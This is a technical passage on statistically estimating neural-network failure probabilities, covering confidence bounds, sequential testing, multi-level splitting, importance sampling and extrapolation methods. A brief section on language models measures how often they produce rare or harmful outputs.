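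The Clopper–Pearson interval is correct at least 95% of the time for every $p$, but it is wider. Thulin (2013), in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, calculated that it is wider than several good approximate intervals by about $1/n$ on average. For 3,000 draws the extra width is 0.03 percentage points, which is small enough to accept in return for the guarantee. Thulin also notes that the binomial distribution often describes the data exactly. It does in random perturbation tests, because the computer makes independent draws from a distribution that the engineer chose.

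The bound is most conservative for very robust networks. With 3,000 draws, the lowest possible upper bound is 0.0998%, so for any network with a smaller failure probability, the bound is correct every time, not just 95% of the time. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) removes this extra conservatism by adding a random number to the calculation, so the bound is correct exactly 95% of the time. The drawback is that two engineers with identical test results can report different bounds.

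### Choosing the number of draws in advance

Before a test, an engineer may want to know how many draws will bring the estimate $\hat p$ within some error $\varepsilon$ of the truth. Hoeffding's inequality gives an answer that holds for every $p$:

$$\Pr\big(|\hat p - p| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

Setting the right side to 0.05 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

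For an error of one percentage point, this is 3.689/0.0002, or 18,445 draws after rounding up.

That number is large partly because the inequality has to cover a failure probability of 50%, where results vary most. Even at 50%, Thulin's formula gives only 9,704 draws for a Clopper–Pearson interval with an average width of two percentage points. If the failure probability is 1%, it gives 476 draws, but the engineer has to guess that probability before sampling.

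Hoeffding's inequality is especially wasteful for showing that failures are rare. Bounding the failure probability at 1% takes 299 draws without a failure, but Hoeffding's inequality requires 18,445. For a bound of 0.1%, the figures are 2,995 and 1,844,440, because Hoeffding's sample size grows with the square of the precision. If 18,445 draws have already been made without a failure, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 0.016% instead of 1%.

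The inequality is still useful because it applies to the average of any independent values between 0 and 1, whereas Clopper–Pearson applies only to counts of failures.

### Stopping early

Fixing the sample size in advance can waste draws. If half of the first 20 perturbations fail, another 2,980 aren't needed to show that the failure probability exceeds 0.1%. But an engineer can't compute an ordinary bound after every draw and stop once it gives the desired result.

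Suppose the true failure probability is 1%, and an engineer wants to show that it is lower. If the engineer tests 299 randomly drawn inputs, there is a 5.0% chance that none will fail, which would lead to the false claim that the probability is below 1%. If one input fails, the engineer might extend the test to 473 inputs in total, where a single failure would also give a 95% upper bound just under 1%. Allowing this second attempt raises the chance of a false claim to 7.6%, and every further attempt raises it more.

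Baluta and colleagues designed PROVERO, a tool that can stop sampling early. The engineer chooses a threshold $\theta$, a tolerance $\eta$ and an allowed chance of error $\delta$. PROVERO should answer "Yes" if the failure probability is at most $\theta$ and "No" if it is above $\theta + \eta$, with at most a chance $\delta$ of being wrong. If the probability is between these values, either answer is acceptable. The tool needs only the network's outputs and independent draws, so it also works on networks that use randomness.

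Telling 10% from 10.1% takes far more draws than telling 10% from 30%, so PROVERO tries easy comparisons first. To compare a lower value $\theta_1$ with a higher value $\theta_2$, it makes

$$n = \frac{\big(\sqrt{3\theta_1} + \sqrt{2\theta_2}\big)^2}{(\theta_2 - \theta_1)^2}\,\ln\frac{1}{\delta'}$$

draws and checks whether the share of failures is above or below a cut-off between the two values. Here $\delta'$ is the chance of error allowed for one comparison. The procedure is:

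1. Compare 0 with $\theta$. If the share of failures is low enough, answer "Yes" and stop.
2. Compare $\theta + \eta$ with 1. If the share is high enough, answer "No" and stop.
3. Otherwise, halve both intervals by moving their outer ends closer to the threshold, and repeat with new draws.
4. Once neither interval is wider than $\eta$, compare $\theta$ directly with $\theta + \eta$.

Each comparison could be wrong, so PROVERO sets $\delta'$ to $\delta$ divided by the largest number of comparisons it might make. With $\theta = 10\%$, $\eta = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, a simple estimate would take more than 55 million draws by Baluta and colleagues' formula. If the true failure probability is 30%, PROVERO returns "No" after 4,246 draws.

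Baluta and colleagues tested 33 networks for handwritten digits and five for ImageNet, the largest with about 50 million nodes. They ran nearly 37,000 tests with different images and perturbation sizes. Fewer than 5% of the digit tests and 2% of the ImageNet tests ended without an answer. For the digit networks, with $\theta = 0.01\%$, $\eta = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 1\%$, PROVERO used 80,424 draws on average, 687 times fewer than the simple estimate needs.

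However, the simple estimate is a weak baseline. A fixed test that makes 10,550 draws and answers "Yes" if at most four fail also keeps both kinds of error below 1% for these thresholds. PROVERO needs more draws because its formulas rest on loose inequalities. Its advantage is greatest when the failure probability is far above the threshold, because it can then answer "No" almost immediately.

The proof of PROVERO's guarantee also has a gap. One of its inequalities holds only if the observed share is at most twice the true probability, and some comparisons break this condition. With $\theta$ and $\eta$ both at 0.1% and $\delta$ at 1%, the first comparison that can give a "No" takes about 17 draws and gives a "No" if any of them fails. A network that fails exactly 0.1% of the time would get this result in about 1.7% of tests, more than the 1% that the guarantee allows. The guarantee against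 a false "Yes" still holds, so the flaw can only make a network look worse than it is.

Voráček instead uses confidence sequences, which update the bound as the draws accumulate. There is a 95% chance that all the bounds are correct, so the engineer may stop at any time. In the simplest version, the engineer updates the bound after 2, 4, 8, 16 draws and so on, allowing a probability of $0.05/(k(k+1))$ that the $k$-th bound is wrong. These probabilities never add up to more than 5%. The bound at any particular point is weaker than if the engineer had fixed the number of draws from the start. After 1,024 clean draws, it is 0.75% rather than 0.29%.

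### A thousand draws on each of a thousand images

Testing 1,000 images with 1,000 perturbations each takes a million runs. Perturbations of the same image tend to succeed or fail together, so these runs are not independent tests of the network.

Suppose a network fails on 1% of possible images under every perturbation and never fails on the rest. The average failure probability is then 1%. A random sample of 1,000 images will contain about ten on which the network fails, but it could easily contain seven or 13. The standard error of the estimate is about 0.31 percentage points. If each image is tested with 1,000 perturbations, treating the million results as independent gives a standard error of 0.01 points, which is about 32 times too small.

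In general, if the engineer samples $N$ images and makes $m$ draws on each, the variance of the estimated average is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}[p(x)] + \frac{\mathrm{E}[p(x)(1-p(x))]}{m}\right).$$

Making more draws per image shrinks only the second term. The first term measures how much images differ from one another, and only using more images reduces its effect. For a fixed number of runs, the estimate of the average is therefore most precise when each run uses a different image. But labelled images cost more than runs, so engineers usually make several draws on each image.

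With a million runs spread over 1,000 images, an engineer can apply Hoeffding's inequality correctly by treating each image's failure rate as one value. The margin for the average failure rate is then 4.3 percentage points. Treating the runs as a million independent values would wrongly reduce the margin to 0.14 points.

The difference matters most when all million runs succeed. The 3/n rule then gives an upper bound of 0.0003%, which is correct for the average over the 1,000 images in the test. For the wider population they came from, the 95% bound is 0.3%, the same as if the engineer had made one draw per image. If 0.3% of the population failed under every perturbation, a sample of 1,000 images would still have a 5% chance of including none of them. Even the 0.3% bound requires the test images to be a random sample of that population, which they may not be for a network in use.

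### Separate claims about many images

An engineer may instead want to bound the failure probability of each image separately. If each of 1,000 bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, as many as 50 may be wrong on average, and the chance that all 1,000 are right could be practically zero.

The usual correction is the union bound, which relies on the fact that the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. To have 95% confidence in all 1,000 claims together, the engineer allows each an error of 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. Bounding each image at 1% then takes

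$$n = \frac{\ln 0.00005}{\ln 0.99} \approx 985$$

clean draws per image, compared with 299 for a single image. A thousand times as many claims therefore need only about 3.3 times as many draws each. The correction wastes very little, since using the independence of the draws between images would save only two or three draws per image. *Revisiting Certified Defense with Differential Privacy on Vision Transformers* (2026) applies the same correction to bounds on several classes of a single image.

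An engineer who only wants to estimate the share of images with a failure probability below a threshold can tolerate some errors on individual images. Suppose each image gets 299 random draws and passes if none fail. An image with a failure probability above 1% passes at most 5% of the time. If 90% of images pass, then roughly 89.5% or more should be below the 1% threshold, apart from sampling error.

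With fewer draws, sorting images by failure probability becomes unreliable. Zhang and colleagues made 100 draws per image, so an image passed their 1% threshold with zero or one failure. An image with a true failure probability of 2% would pass this test 40% of the time, while one at 0.5% would fail it 9% of the time. Even with no failures in 100 draws, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is 3%. Their figures can show large differences between networks, but they do not establish that any particular image has a failure probability below 1%.

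Choosing the best of several results also amounts to making several claims. If an engineer tests ten networks, each with a failure probability of 1%, there is a 40% chance that at least one gets through 299 draws without a failure. The usual bound for that network would not account for the other nine tests. The simplest remedy is to test the chosen network on new draws. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) takes the same precaution within a single test, using one set of draws to choose a class and an independent set to bound its probability.

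### What "95% confident" means

The 95% means that the procedure gives a correct bound in at least 95% of repetitions. Voráček points out that this doesn't guarantee anything about an individual result once the engineer has it.

Observing 3,000 draws without a failure does not mean there is a 95% chance that this network's failure probability is below 0.1%. Suppose a laboratory tests only networks with a failure probability of 0.2%. About one in 400 of them will get through 3,000 draws without a failure, and the 0.1% bound will be wrong for every one that does. The procedure still gives correct bounds at least 95% of the time, because the other 399 get higher bounds, nearly all of them correct. To calculate the chance that a particular bound is right, the engineer would have to assume, before the test, how common robust and fragile networks are, as Bayesian statistics does.

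The 95% confidence level also accounts only for chance in the sampling. It does not account for a perturbation distribution that differs from the disturbances the system will meet, wrong labels, or errors in the test program. A small bound does not rule out failing perturbations either. The linear network with three pixel values has failing perturbations in its ball, but a test with 100 uniform draws would miss all of them 57% of the time.

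## Estimating very small failure probabilities

Some systems must meet failure limits far too strict to check with a few thousand random samples. *RoMA* (Levy and Katz, 2021) cites aviation guidance that an extremely improbable failure should have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour of operation. A camera that takes 30 images a second takes 108,000 an hour. If every wrong answer counted as such a failure, a network that got one image in a billion wrong would fail about 100,000 times as often as the limit allows.

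Plain random sampling becomes impractical long before that. If an engineer estimates a failure probability $p$ from $n$ draws, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{np}}.$$

Estimating a failure probability $p$ with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures. Since $n$ draws produce $np$ failures on average, a probability of one in a billion requires about $10^{11}$ draws. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour to run five million draws through a network with two million parameters. At that speed, $10^{11}$ draws would take more than two years.

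### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues adapted a method called adaptive multi-level splitting, which goes back to work on particle transmission in 1951. Instead of waiting for a failure, it estimates the probability of getting a little closer to one, then the probability of getting closer still, and multiplies the results. If $L_1 > L_2 > \dots > L_{K-1}$ are margins on the way down to zero, then

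$$p = \Pr(m \le L_1)\,\Pr(m \le L_2 \mid m \le L_1)\cdots\Pr(m \le 0 \mid m \le L_{K-1}).$$

Each factor can be as large as one in ten, which a modest sample is enough to estimate. The hard part is drawing perturbations that are already below a given level. The method does this by reusing the ones that got there in the previous round:

1. Draw $N$ perturbations from the perturbation distribution and run the network on each.
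2. Rank them by margin and set the level so that the lowest tenth are at or below it. If this would put the level below zero, set it to zero.
3. Record the fraction at or below the level. This is one tenth in every round except possibly the last.
4. Discard the other perturbations and copy the survivors at random until there are $N$ again.
5. Move each copy $M$ times, so that copies of the same survivor spread out.
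6. Repeat from step 2 until the level reaches zero, then multiply the recorded fractions.

The moves in step 5 follow the Metropolis–Hastings rule. For each move, the program proposes a small random change to the perturbation and runs the network on the result. If the new perturbation is inside the allowed set and its margin is at or below the level, the copy moves there. Otherwise it stays where it was. If the distribution is not uniform, the program also sometimes rejects a move to a less likely perturbation. After enough moves, the copies are spread out as if the engineer had drawn them at random from all the allowed perturbations with margins at or below the level.

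Tiny moves barely separate the copies, and large ones nearly always end above the level. Webb and colleagues halved the step size when fewer than 23.4% of a copy's moves were accepted and raised it by 2% when more were accepted.

For example, the linear network with three pixel values has a margin of 0.08 on the original image. Under uniform draws, a tenth of the perturbations have a margin below 0.033, a tenth of those have a margin below 0.004, and 56% of those cause a failure. Multiplying 0.1 by 0.1 by 0.56 gives a failure probability of 0.56%, or about one in 180, which is also what plain sampling gives.

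### One in a billion in nine rounds

A probability of one in a billion is one tenth to the ninth power, so the method needs nine rounds. Webb and colleagues used 10,000 perturbations and 1,000 moves per copy in their first experiment. With those settings, each round takes ten million runs of the network, and all nine take about 90 million. Plain sampling would need roughly 1,100 times as many runs for a 10% error.

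Splitting saves more runs as failures become rarer. For a failure probability of one in a trillion, it takes 12 rounds and 120 million runs, while plain sampling takes $10^{14}$ runs.

In the ideal case, where the copies behave like independent draws, the error is also easy to calculate. The relative standard error of a fraction of one tenth, estimated from 10,000 perturbations, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 10{,}000}} = 3\%.$$

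Nine such errors combine to $3\% \times \sqrt{9} = 9\%$. The real error is larger if the moves leave copies of the same survivor close together, because 10,000 similar perturbations carry less information than 10,000 independent ones.

### Tests against known answers

Webb and colleagues first tried the method on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. The network came with 500 properties that a formal verifier could settle. For 172 of them, at least one input violates the property, and the other 328 hold for every input. Splitting found violations of all 172. Plain sampling with $10^{10}$ draws missed eight, which suggests that each has a violation probability below about three in ten billion. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling.

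Both methods correctly gave zero for the other 328 properties, but this is weak evidence of accuracy. Each method gives a positive estimate only after finding a violation, so both were certain to give zero for any property with no violations.

Repeating the estimates 30 times gave almost the same values, and these matched the estimates from plain sampling wherever plain sampling found enough violations to compare. The share of perturbations kept in each round mattered more than the number of perturbations. Keeping a quarter or a half instead of a tenth biased the estimates for rarer violations, unless each copy made many moves.

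The next tests used image classifiers with uniform noise from the pixel ball. For small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, splitting took a few minutes per estimate, while $5 \times 10^9$ plain draws took about 20 minutes. On MNIST, 250 moves per copy gave acceptable accuracy. CIFAR-10 images, which have about four times as many values, needed more moves.

The largest network was a DenseNet with about two million parameters, trained to sort small photographs into 100 classes. Memory limited the method to 300 perturbations at a time, which raises the ideal error for a one-in-a-billion probability from 9% to 52%. An error of 52% is still small enough to distinguish one in a billion from one in a hundred million. Each estimate took five to 15 minutes and agreed with the estimate from five million plain random draws where those draws included failures.

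These comparisons check the method only where plain sampling also works. Five million draws rarely find a failure with a probability of one in a billion. For the rarest failures on the image networks, the evidence for the estimates is that they stabilized as the number of moves increased, but they would also stabilize if every run missed the same group of failures.

### When the estimate is zero

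If no perturbation causes a failure, the level never reaches zero and the method would run forever. Webb and colleagues therefore set a cut-off, $P_{\min}$. The running estimate can only fall, so once it is below the cut-off, the program stops and reports a failure probability of zero. In an experiment on networks trained for robustness, they set $P_{\min}$ to $e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$.

A result of zero means that the estimate fell below the cut-off, but the true probability can be much higher if failures lie in an isolated pocket. Suppose that one perturbation in a billion causes a failure, but the perturbations around the pocket have ordinary margins. The first 10,000 draws will almost certainly miss the pocket. Later rounds then concentrate on the perturbations with the lowest margins elsewhere, and small moves from there may never reach it. PGD can get stuck for the same reason,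 although splitting starts from many more points.

Webb and colleagues say the method may be unsuitable against an explicit and effective adversary, who could use failures whose total probability is below the cut-off or even zero.

Very small estimates are also sensitive to the choice of perturbation distribution. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* points out that all these methods take this distribution as known. Suppose the noise in each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values is independent, and the true probability density of each value's noise is 0.1% higher across the failing region than the engineer assumed. The true failure probability is then $1.001^{3072}$, or about 22, times the estimate.

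### Replacing one perturbation at a time

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) turns splitting into a test with a stated chance of error. At each step, its "last particle" method discards only the perturbation with the highest margin, replaces it with a copy of one of the others, and moves the copy a few dozen times. With $N$ perturbations, each replacement multiplies the estimated failure probability by $1 - 1/N$.

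If each replacement behaves like an independent draw from below the current level, the number needed before all $N$ perturbations cause failures follows a Poisson distribution with mean $N\ln(1/p)$. The engineer chooses a critical probability $p_c$ and an allowed chance of error $\alpha$, then finds the smallest whole number $m$ for which

$$\Pr\big[\mathrm{Poisson}(N \ln(1/p_c)) \ge m\big] \le \alpha.$$

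The network passes if the method makes $m$ replacements before all the perturbations cause failures. A network whose failure probability is at least $p_c$ passes with probability at most $\alpha$.

With two perturbations, a critical probability of $10^{-10}$ and a 1% chance of error, the test needs $m = 64$ replacements. At 40 moves per replacement, it takes 2,560 runs of the network. A plain test would need about 46 billion draws without a failure to reach the same conclusion. Lowering the critical probability to $10^{-30}$ raises $m$ only to 167.

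A group of only two perturbations is suitable for a pass-or-fail test but gives a poor estimate of the probability. If the true value is one in a billion, a run typically takes about 41 replacements, each of which halves the estimate. The result is about $5 \times 10^{-13}$, which is 2,000 times too low. The average over many runs is still correct, but only because a few runs give estimates that are far too high.

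The 1% guarantee also depends on the moves. Tit and colleagues proved that the method approaches the ideal behaviour as the number of moves grows, but this does not establish that 40 moves are enough. Using two perturbations adds another problem, because both descend from the same draw after the first replacement.

Tit and colleagues tested the method on 225 combinations of aircraft collision-avoidance networks and properties, with a critical probability of $10^{-50}$. A formal verifier proved 107 of the properties and disproved another 112. The method passed all 107 that were proved, but it also passed nine of the 112 that were disproved, in each of ten repetitions. They concluded that the critical probability was still too high. However, these networks have only five inputs, so a compact failing region with a probability of $10^{-50}$ would span about one ten-billionth of each input's range.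 It seems at least as likely that the moves never reached the failures.

The method is fast enough for large networks. On ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, it averaged 1,537 runs and 34 seconds per image with a critical probability of $10^{-15}$. When each pixel value could change by up to 2% of its range, 81 of 100 images passed.

### Using gradients to find the rare region

Random moves become inefficient when an image has many pixels, because few random directions lower the margin. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, used the gradient to choose better ones. Splitting has a hard boundary at each level, which gives a gradient nothing to follow, so they replaced it with a smooth weight,

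$$e^{-\beta V(\delta)}, \qquad V(\delta) = \max\big(0,\; m(x+\delta)\big).$$

When $\beta$ is zero, every perturbation has the same weight. As $\beta$ rises, perturbations with high margins get less weight, until only failures count. The average weight is then the failure probability. As with splitting, the method estimates this probability in stages and multiplies the results.

At each stage, the program moves the perturbations by combining a step along the gradient with random noise, then accepts or rejects each move using a version of the Metropolis–Hastings rule. The noise and rejections ensure that perturbations are sampled in proportion to their probability, so the program estimates the probability of failure, while an adversarial attack only tries to lower the margin to find an example of failure. If gradient masking makes the gradient useless, the moves become inefficient, but the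 method would still give the correct estimate if run for long enough.

On one MNIST image, the gradient version gave accurate estimates with ten moves per stage, while the method of Webb and colleagues needed at least 500. On an ImageNet photograph classified by ResNet18, their method returned zero even with its largest settings, while the gradient version found a positive probability. Tit and colleagues had no independent measurement of the true probability on MNIST, so they used a much longer run of their own method as the reference. They tested only one photograph for each of two ImageNet networks.

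All these methods tend to err in the unsafe direction. With too few moves, they underestimated the failure probability, sometimes by many orders of magnitude. An engineer can check for this by increasing the number of moves and seeing whether the estimate keeps rising.

Importance sampling draws more often from the region where failures are likely, then corrects for the extra draws. In the network with three pixel values, every failure has lower first and third values and a higher second value. One eighth of the pixel ball meets these conditions. If the engineer draws only from that eighth, 4.4% of the draws fail. Dividing by eight gives the original 0.56%, and the engineer needs far fewer draws for the same precision.

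The estimate is too low if any failures lie outside the chosen region. With thousands of pixels, the corrections can also vary so much that a few samples largely determine the result, which is why Webb and colleagues avoided importance sampling. *Fast Reliability Estimation for Neural Networks with Adversarial Attack-Driven Importance Sampling* (Tit and Furon, 2024) uses adversarial attacks to find the region. Tit and Furon acknowledge that the estimate then depends on how well the attack works, and that the method can't handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

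### Fitting a distribution and extending it

Splitting has to reach a failure before it can give a positive estimate. A much quicker method is to measure how close ordinary perturbations come to causing a failure, fit a curve to the results, and extrapolate it to estimate the probability of failure.

RoMA, the method of Levy and Katz, estimates the probability of failure from the highest confidence that the network gives to any wrong class. It counts a failure only if that confidence is above a threshold such as 0.6, because Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system would warn its operator about a less confident answer. For one CIFAR-10 image, 10,000 perturbed copies had an average wrong-class confidence of 0.499 with a standard deviation of 0.059. A threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above that average, so about 4% of perturbations are failures if the values follow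 a normal distribution.

The assumption of normality usually fails. Levy and Katz checked it with the Anderson–Darling test, which compares a sample with the normal distribution and gives extra weight to the tails. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images passed. For the others, RoMA applies the Box–Cox transformation,

$$x \mapsto \frac{x^\lambda - 1}{\lambda},$$

or $\ln x$ if $\lambda$ is zero. Standard software chooses the $\lambda$ that makes the values look most normal. RoMA transforms the threshold in the same way and repeats the test. If the values still do not look normal, it gives no answer. For one image, a $\lambda$ of 0.534 put the threshold 3.71 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a failure probability of about one in 10,000.

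With 1,000 perturbations per image, RoMA estimated the failure probability for 90% of the test images in 37 minutes. The average was 2.9% for cats and 0.6% for trucks. These averages leave out the other 10% of images, which may be more or less robust than the rest.

Levy and Katz argue that the Anderson–Darling test guarantees sound scores, but the test examines only the values in the sample, and the failures of interest may be too rare to appear there. Suppose that 99.99% of perturbations give normally distributed values, and the threshold is six standard deviations above their average. Under the fitted curve, the failure probability is one in a billion. If the other 0.01% of perturbations make the network confidently give a wrong answer, the true probability is one in 10,000, which is 100,000 times higher. In 90% of cases, a sample of 1,000 would contain none of these perturbations, so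 the test could not detect them.

Small errors in the fit also cause large relative errors in the tail probabilities. With 1,000 draws, the standard error of the estimated standard deviation is about 2.2%. If the true standard deviation is larger than the estimate by that amount, a failure probability estimated at one in a billion is actually more than two in a billion, even if the distribution is exactly normal.

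A later version, *gRoMA* (2023), measures robustness globally instead of around one image. Levy and others have also adapted the approach to language models, where the perturbations are rewordings that should preserve the meaning. Both still depend on how well the fitted distribution describes the tail.

### Extrapolating the steepest gradient

CLEVER, which Weng and colleagues proposed in 2018, uses a fitted tail to estimate the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, not the share of perturbations that do. It relies on the fact that a small perturbation can't bring the margin to zero if the margin never falls steeply. In the network with three pixel values, the absolute weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 sum to 1, so changing each value by at most $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by at most $\varepsilon$. Since the margin starts at 0.08, no change smaller than 0.08 can cause a failure.

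In a real network the gradient varies from point to point, and the calculation requires the steepest gradient anywhere in the ball. CLEVER draws batches of random points and records the steepest gradient in each batch. It then fits a reverse Weibull distribution, a curve from extreme-value theory with an upper limit, to these maxima. Dividing the original margin by the fitted limit gives an estimated lower bound on the smallest failing perturbation.

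Goodfellow objected in the same year that gradient masking can make this estimate far too high. For a network that rounds its pixel values, nearly all the sampled gradients are zero, so the estimated lower bound is infinite even if a small change causes a failure. Webb and colleagues add that the estimated bound is often higher than a known upper bound on the size of the smallest perturbation that causes a failure, which shows that the estimate is wrong.

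CLEVER's theory assumes that the output never jumps, so it doesn't cover networks that round their inputs. But CLEVER can also fail when there are no jumps. If the margin drops steeply in only one millionth of the ball, 500,000 random points will miss that part 61% of the time, and the fit will use only the gentler slopes elsewhere.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with extrapolation on events of known probability. They gave random prompts of eight kinds, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of computer code, to small language models with one, two or four layers. Each method estimated how often a model would output a particular next token (a word or part of a word), using only 65,536 runs of the model. They calculated the reference probabilities, which ranged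 from one in 100,000 to one in a billion, from more than four billion random prompts.

The importance-sampling methods changed the prompts to make the target token more likely, then corrected the estimate for this change. They did best, although they often returned zero because none of the prompts they sampled produced the target. One of the extrapolation methods fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, much as RoMA does with confidences. It was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, even though Wu and Hilton had tuned its formula using the true probabilities.

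The better extrapolation method split each of the model's internal activations into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 samples into more than four billion artificial ones. This would be accurate if the parts were independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation because some failures may be too hard to find by searching. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code for its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but easy to estimate that code's probability by treating the output as random. Their experiments were much simpler than real use, since the prompts consisted of independently chosen tokens and each event was the output of a single token.

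Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, applied multi-level splitting to the same test. Text can't change by a small amount as a pixel value can, so they moved the model's internal activations instead. This required fitting a distribution to the activations, and they chose one with heavier tails than the normal distribution. Some estimates were still far too low, which they traced mainly to errors in the fitted tail rather than to too few moves. An activation the method finds may also not correspond to any actual text.

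The best method depended on how errors were scored. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, splitting generally beat the method that recombines activations. When underestimates were penalized much more, the recombining method did best because its estimates tended to be too high. Wu and Hilton's original score penalized an estimate ten times too low nearly five times as much as one ten times too high. The reference probabilities are also uncertain, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would occur only about four times in the four billion prompts.

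Fitting only the most extreme observations can work better than fitting all of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured the probability that each of many requests would draw dangerous information from a model. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. A curve fitted to the whole sample gave a forecast that was too low 72% of the time. A line fitted to only the ten highest values, after a transformation suggested by extreme-value theory, gave one that was too low 34% of the time. The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but they are sensitive to which requests are sampled because the line is fitted to only ten points.

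A language model can also give different answers to the same request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful questions. The model gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it always chose its most likely next token, and at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it sampled 10,000 answers to each.

To estimate such probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. This comparison tests the method only for probabilities of about one in 10,000 or higher. They also found that rewording a question, without trying to trick the model, could change the probability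 of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

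## Why random tests and worst-case tests disagree

A network can look almost perfectly robust in a random test and have no robustness at all under attack. Zhang and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in PRBench, for which they trained 229 models on seven datasets with 13 training methods. These are their results, in percent, for three versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy without perturbation | Correct answers kept under random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
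|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85 | 97.64 | 0.0 |
| On random noise | 94.17 | 99.12 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial | 83.83 | 99.63 | 46.34 |

The noise was drawn uniformly from the pixel ball of radius 8/255, or about 0.03. The noise column covers only the images the network classified correctly without noise, while the attack column covers the whole test set. If the attack column also covered only correctly classified images, the adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack would be 55% instead of 46%. The two zeros in that column would stay zero, so the different denominators do not explain the gap between noise and attack accuracy.

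A larger network does not close the gap between random and worst-case accuracy either. After ordinary training, ViT-Large, a pretrained transformer with 307 million parameters, kept 99.3% of its correct answers under the same noise, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was again 0.0%.

### Random and chosen steps in 3,072 dimensions

A network can pass random tests and fail worst-case tests because a random perturbation rarely points towards a failure. The decision boundary is the surface on which the network's answer changes. Suppose the boundary is flat near some image and 0.5 away in straight-line distance (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes). An attacker who knows the direction of the boundary needs a step only slightly longer than 0.5 to change the network's answer.

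Now suppose that an engineer adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of the image's 3,072 values. The typical length of this noise is $\sigma\sqrt{3072}$, so a length of 5 means that $\sigma$ is about 0.09. Most of the noise moves the image parallel to the boundary, which has no effect on the answer. The part that points straight at the boundary is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. It has to exceed 0.5, which is 5.54 standard deviations:

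$$p = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.5}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi(-5.54) \approx 1.5 \times 10^{-8},$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal value is below $z$. The noise is ten times as long as the chosen step, yet it causes a failure only about once in 67 million draws. In three dimensions, noise of the same typical length would cause a failure 43% of the time.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a general version of this result in *Robustness of classifiers*. If the boundary is flat enough, a step in a random direction typically has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the shortest failing step to cause a failure, where $d$ is the number of input values. The factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 for the ImageNet photographs they used.

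They also considered an attacker who can choose only among combinations of $m$ random patterns. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the attacker needs a step ten times as long as the shortest one, which may still be too faint to see. In one demonstration, they combined faint copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" into a perturbation that nobody would notice, and the network labelled the perturbed picture a pineapple.

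PRBench draws its noise from the pixel ball, and *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) extended the result to this case. In a linear network with weights $w_i$, the worst perturbation lowers the margin by $\varepsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, while uniform noise changes it by a random amount with standard deviation $\varepsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2/3}$. If all 3,072 weights are the same size, the worst-case drop is $\sqrt{3 \times 3072} = 96$ times that standard deviation.

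If 1% of random draws fail on an image, its margin is 2.33 of these standard deviations. An attacker could cancel that margin with about 1/41 of the allowed change, which at a radius of 8/255 is about a fifth of one brightness step per pixel value. A network can therefore do well on the noise test and still fail on every image under attack.

The gap depends on how many pixel values affect the answer and on whether those values change independently. Franceschi and colleagues note that if a linear classifier uses only one input value, the problem is effectively one-dimensional and the factor of $\sqrt{d}$ disappears. The gap also shrinks when the noise is correlated in a direction that affects the network's output. For example, if all the weights are positive, darkening every pixel by the same amount is the worst perturbation of that size, and random changes in overall brightness will often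 produce it.

### Where the boundary bends

Real decision boundaries are not flat, so Fawzi and colleagues checked the formula on four networks, using 1,000 images for each. When the attacker could use only one hundredth of the dimensions, it needed a step that was on average 4% to 10% longer than $\sqrt{d/m}$ predicts. In two-dimensional slices, the boundaries were nearly straight except at corners where the boundaries of two classes meet. The theorem allows for these corners because it requires only the boundary between each pair of classes to be nearly flat.

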